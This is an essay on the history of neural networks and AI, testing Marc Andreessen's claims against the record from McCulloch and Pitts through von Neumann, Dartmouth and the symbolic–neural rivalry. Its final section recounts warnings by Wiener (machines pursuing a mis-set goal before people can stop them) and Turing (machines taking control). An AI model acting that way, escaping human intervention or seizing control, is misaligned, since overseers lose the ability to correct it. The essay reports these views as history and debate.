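| Sense of "first" | Work that fits |
|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of nerve networks | Rashevsky, by 1936, building on his 1933 theory of a single fiber |
| Network of graded units with the ReLU shape | Householder, 1941 |
| Logical and computational model of a nerve network | McCulloch and Pitts, 1943 |
| Network trained from examples | Machines of the 1950s, of which Rosenblatt's perceptron (1958) is the best known; linear regression, around 1800, on Schmidhuber's definition |

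## The computer, the field of AI and the eighty years after 1943

Andreessen also wrote that work on AI began "simultaneous with the invention of the computer". Whether that is true depends on what counts as a computer. A modern one is electronic, can perform any kind of calculation, and keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Engineers developed these features at different times, and no working machine combined them until 1948. The table lists the main candidates, with dates from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*.

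| Date | Machine | Claim to be first | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Alan Turing's universal machine | Kept its program in memory | Existed only on paper |
| 1939–1942 | Atanasoff–Berry Computer, Iowa | Calculated with vacuum tubes | Solved only linear equations, and never reliably |
| 1941 | Konrad Zuse's Z3, Berlin | Worked, and was general-purpose | Had slow mechanical switches and no stored program |
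| 1944 | Colossus, Bletchley Park | Worked, and was fully electronic | Did only codebreaking, and needed rewiring for each new task |
| 1945 | ENIAC, Philadelphia | Larger and more flexible than Colossus | Also needed rewiring |
| 1948 | The "Baby", Manchester | Electronic, general-purpose and stored-program | Was tiny; its first program had 17 instructions |

Randell's *The COLOSSUS* dates the machine to 1943, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that codebreakers used it from February 1944. Both can be right, because the engineers had Colossus running in their London laboratory in December 1943, before they moved it to Bletchley Park. McCulloch and Pitts's paper also came out in December 1943.

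Definitions of the computer also differ. The web page *What is a Computer?* classes Zuse's machines and Colossus as "pre-computers" and puts the breakthrough in 1945, when Turing and John von Neumann each designed a stored-program computer. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing*, credit Turing with the basic principle, which he described in 1936. But on almost any definition, the first working computer arrived between 1941 and 1948. The 1943 paper falls within those years, so "simultaneous" is fair if it means the same decade.

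### Von Neumann's neurons

The 1943 paper was also directly connected to the computer. In June 1945 von Neumann, a mathematician advising the group that built ENIAC, drafted a plan for its successor, the EDVAC. The historian Thomas Haigh, in his article *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, calls this draft the first description of the basic architecture of modern computers.

Von Neumann cited the 1943 paper and described his circuits as networks of its idealized neurons. Like McCulloch and Pitts, he left out most of the complications of real nerve cells, and he noted that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could do the same job. Wartime restrictions limited what he could write about the machine's electronics, and this approach let him describe its logic without specifying them.

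The neurons are well suited to arithmetic. Suppose a circuit adds two binary numbers, one column per time step, starting from the right. In each column it must add two digits and any carry from the column before. A neuron with a threshold of 2 can work out the carry if it receives both digits and, through a loop, its own previous output, because it then fires whenever at least two of the three are 1.

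In binary, 3 and 1 are 11 and 01. When they are added, the neuron receives two 1s in the first column and fires. In the second column it receives one 1 from the numbers and another from its own loop, so it fires again. In the third column it receives only the 1 from the loop, so it does not fire. A digit of the answer is 1 when exactly one or all three of the inputs are 1, which happens only in the third column. The answer is therefore 100, or 4. A few more neurons can produce these digits.

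Piccinini traces part of modern logic design, the branch of engineering that deals with logic circuits, to von Neumann's use of the 1943 paper. He also notes that Turing cited von Neumann's draft in his own 1945 plan for a computer and, according to Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, was using von Neumann's notation by 1946.

But people would have built computers without McCulloch and Pitts's paper, which didn't mention them. The Z3 and the Atanasoff–Berry Computer came before it, Colossus was running by the time it appeared, and work on ENIAC had begun. Turing had described the stored program in 1936, and the ENIAC engineer J. Presper Eckert seems to have reached the idea independently before von Neumann joined the group. Shannon's 1938 work had already given engineers a way to describe switching circuits in logic. McCulloch and Pitts gave von Neumann a convenient way to describe and design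 a computer's parts.

The EDVAC draft doesn't fit well with the story Andreessen told in 2026, in which the industry modeled the computer on the adding machine rather than the brain. Von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's networks to design the kind of computer the industry went on to build. McCulloch and Pitts had described those networks in mathematical logic, although Futurist Speaker, a blog that retells Andreessen's story, has McCulloch favoring neural networks over "pure mathematical logic". Andreessen is right that the industry mostly ignored machines that learn by adjusting their connections, but McCulloch and Pitts hadn't proposed building any.

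Von Neumann later came to doubt the comparison between neurons and switches. According to Haigh, von Neumann was dying of cancer when he was writing lectures in which he argued that real neurons aren't equivalent to switches because they mix digital and analog methods.

### When AI began

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when John McCarthy of Dartmouth College proposed a summer workshop on the subject. Participants in the workshop, held in 1956, included Shannon, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Haigh writes that, strictly speaking, the history of AI begins with the 1955 proposal. He adds that "AI" started as a brand, which researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support, and that it absorbed several kinds of existing research. Neural networks were one of these, already established as part of cybernetics.

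Turing's work is the best evidence that people worked on AI before it had a name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, colleagues at Bletchley Park remembered him talking during the war about machines that could learn from experience, or solve problems by searching through possible solutions with rules of thumb. He also circulated a typed report on machine intelligence, now lost. In 1947 he told an audience in London that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". This goal is much closer to the aims of AI than anything in the 1943 paper, which was about brains.

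Working programs followed soon after. In November 1951 a chess program by Dietrich Prinz ran on a computer at Manchester. It tried every possibility and could solve only simple problems in which White mates in two moves. By the summer of 1952, still before Dartmouth, Christopher Strachey's program on the same machine could play a whole game of checkers.

Minsky, who attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, provides a more direct link between the 1943 paper and AI. In 1951, as a graduate student, he and Dean Edmonds built SNARC, a network of about 40 artificial neurons that simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. When the rat did well, the machine strengthened the connections it had just used, so it could learn from results, which the 1943 nets couldn't do. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* puts the machine under the heading "Neural networks want to work". Minsky later recalled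 that it worked even though he and Edmonds never found all the faults in its wiring.

Lettvin remembered the paper's influence in a similar way. In a passage that Piccinini quotes, he says neurobiologists ignored the theory completely, and that it inspired the future enthusiasts of "a new venture, now called Artificial Intelligence". Lettvin isn't always reliable, since he claimed that McCulloch and Pitts didn't know of Turing's 1936 paper, although they referred to Turing machines in their own. But Piccinini's account of the 1943 paper's reception supports him here.

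Haigh also notes, in Andreessen's favor, that many people in the 1940s thought of the computer itself as a thinking machine. Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains* (1949), counted as thinking any machine that handled information and could flexibly control its own sequence of operations. The founders of AI reserved the word "thinking" for difficult activities such as proving theorems or using language, which Haigh calls a retreat from the idea that every digital computer already thinks. By Berkeley's definition, AI and the computer started together because they were the same thing. Few people would accept that definition today, but Turing's work is enough to date AI research to the 1940s without it.

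### Eighty years of rivals

Andreessen next claims that "entire generations of AI scientists" worked on AI, and that many died before it succeeded. Pitts died in May 1969 and McCulloch that September. In April, Pitts had written to McCulloch from a hospital bed, comparing their illnesses and hoping they could meet again to talk about philosophy. Perhaps the best example of what Andreessen had in mind is Frank Rosenblatt, whose perceptron was much closer to today's trained networks and who died in a boating accident in 1971.

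But for much of the period the leading AI scientists weren't working on neural networks. According to Haigh, the Association for Computing Machinery gave its Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, to 11 men in the award's first decade. Four were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who by then all favored symbolic AI. In 1955 Newell and Simon devised the Logic Theorist. The program proved theorems by searching through possible steps and dropping the unpromising ones, and no part of it resembled a nerve cell.

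The two groups competed for a long time. Newell wrote that he and his allies had defined AI around symbols, so that "the continuous-system folks ended up in electrical-engineering departments" while the AI people went into computer science. Minsky gave up on neural networks, and in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what simple ones can't do. One of its main examples is telling whether an odd number of inputs are on, which no single threshold unit can do even with two inputs. Haigh refers to a citation analysis in which neural network research was more prominent than symbolic AI through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but fell far behind it in the 1970s and 1980s.

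Some of Andreessen's "legends" therefore thought that others were wasting their time. Minsky is an especially difficult case, because he built an early neural network and was also one of the best-known critics of the approach.

One defense of Andreessen's single line of descent is that the rival approaches had a common origin. Piccinini reports that the philosopher Margaret Boden has traced both neural networks and symbolic AI to the 1943 paper. This is plausible, since McCulloch and Pitts described thought both as logic and as the activity of a network, and researchers could take up either half. But even if Boden is right, a common origin doesn't make the symbolic researchers contributors to the transformer, and Andreessen credits the generations with working toward the present success.

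Neural networks also became useful earlier than he implies. In June 1996 American banks began reading checks with a system built around neural networks, developed by Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's laboratories. It was soon reading millions a day. Andreessen's statement in January 2026 that "essentially it didn't work" until ChatGPT is therefore an exaggeration, although nothing before ChatGPT came close to its range or number of users.

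The symbolic researchers had successes too, though often not the ones they wanted. To support his AI projects, McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp and invented garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs. He also promoted timesharing, which let many people use one expensive computer at once. In 1968 a team working on a robot called Shakey published A*, which became one of the standard methods for finding a route. Haigh thinks early AI achieved none of its main goals, but that one could easily argue these by-products repaid the money spent. By the time McCarthy died in 2011, programmers everywhere relied on some of his inventions.

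### The pioneers who warned

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, belongs to this history through his own work and through Pitts, who moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1943 to work with him. He was also one of the first prominent scientists to warn about intelligent machines. *The Original AI Doomer* (Anslow, 2023), published three days before Andreessen's essay, is the article about Wiener that Andreessen links to as evidence of an early panic. It also describes Wiener as a pioneer whose work laid the foundations of the current AI boom, which makes him one of the legends.

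Wiener gave his fullest warning in a 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* printed as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by disputing the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of play, he wrote, checkers programs that learned from their own games could beat the person who had programmed them. Their programmers couldn't foresee their tactics, and so no longer fully controlled them.

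He then argued that people must know when to switch off a machine as well as be able to do it, and that a fast machine may do its damage before anyone understands what is happening. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In a nuclear war, a machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend. If people can't intervene in time, he wrote, they need to be certain that the goal they have given the machine is what they want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

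Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of these checkers programs, disagreed. Anslow quotes his reply that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Andreessen similarly argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. This answers the fear that machines will come to resent their owners, but it is weak against Wiener's bottle factory example. The machine there needs no will of its own, because it is exactly following the wrong instruction its owner gave it.

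Anslow objects that Wiener's prophecies didn't come true. In 1949 Wiener predicted that factories almost without workers would bring mass unemployment and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Nothing so severe happened in the decades that followed, which is a good reason to distrust his timing. It is weaker evidence against his argument that a machine can follow an instruction too literally, because that argument doesn't depend on a date.

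Turing had made a more sweeping prediction some years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he wrote for a BBC radio discussion program. He said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He mentioned the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined the same thing and whom Wiener also cited. Turing sounded more amused than alarmed and didn't call for anyone to stop the research, but he took seriously a possibility that Andreessen calls a "superstitious handwave".

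Geoffrey Hinton, unlike Turing and Wiener, lived to see the research succeed. He kept working on neural networks through the years when most AI researchers saw little value in them. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. Andreessen links to the Times report in his essay.

Andreessen could reply that founding a field doesn't make a person right about its risks. Knowing how to train a network is different from knowing what companies, governments and criminals will do with it, or how capable it will be in twenty years. The pioneers also disagree with each other. LeCun, whose networks read the checks, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Bengio shares many of Hinton's fears, but LeCun rejects them, arguing that intelligence doesn't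 bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build machines with safe goals.
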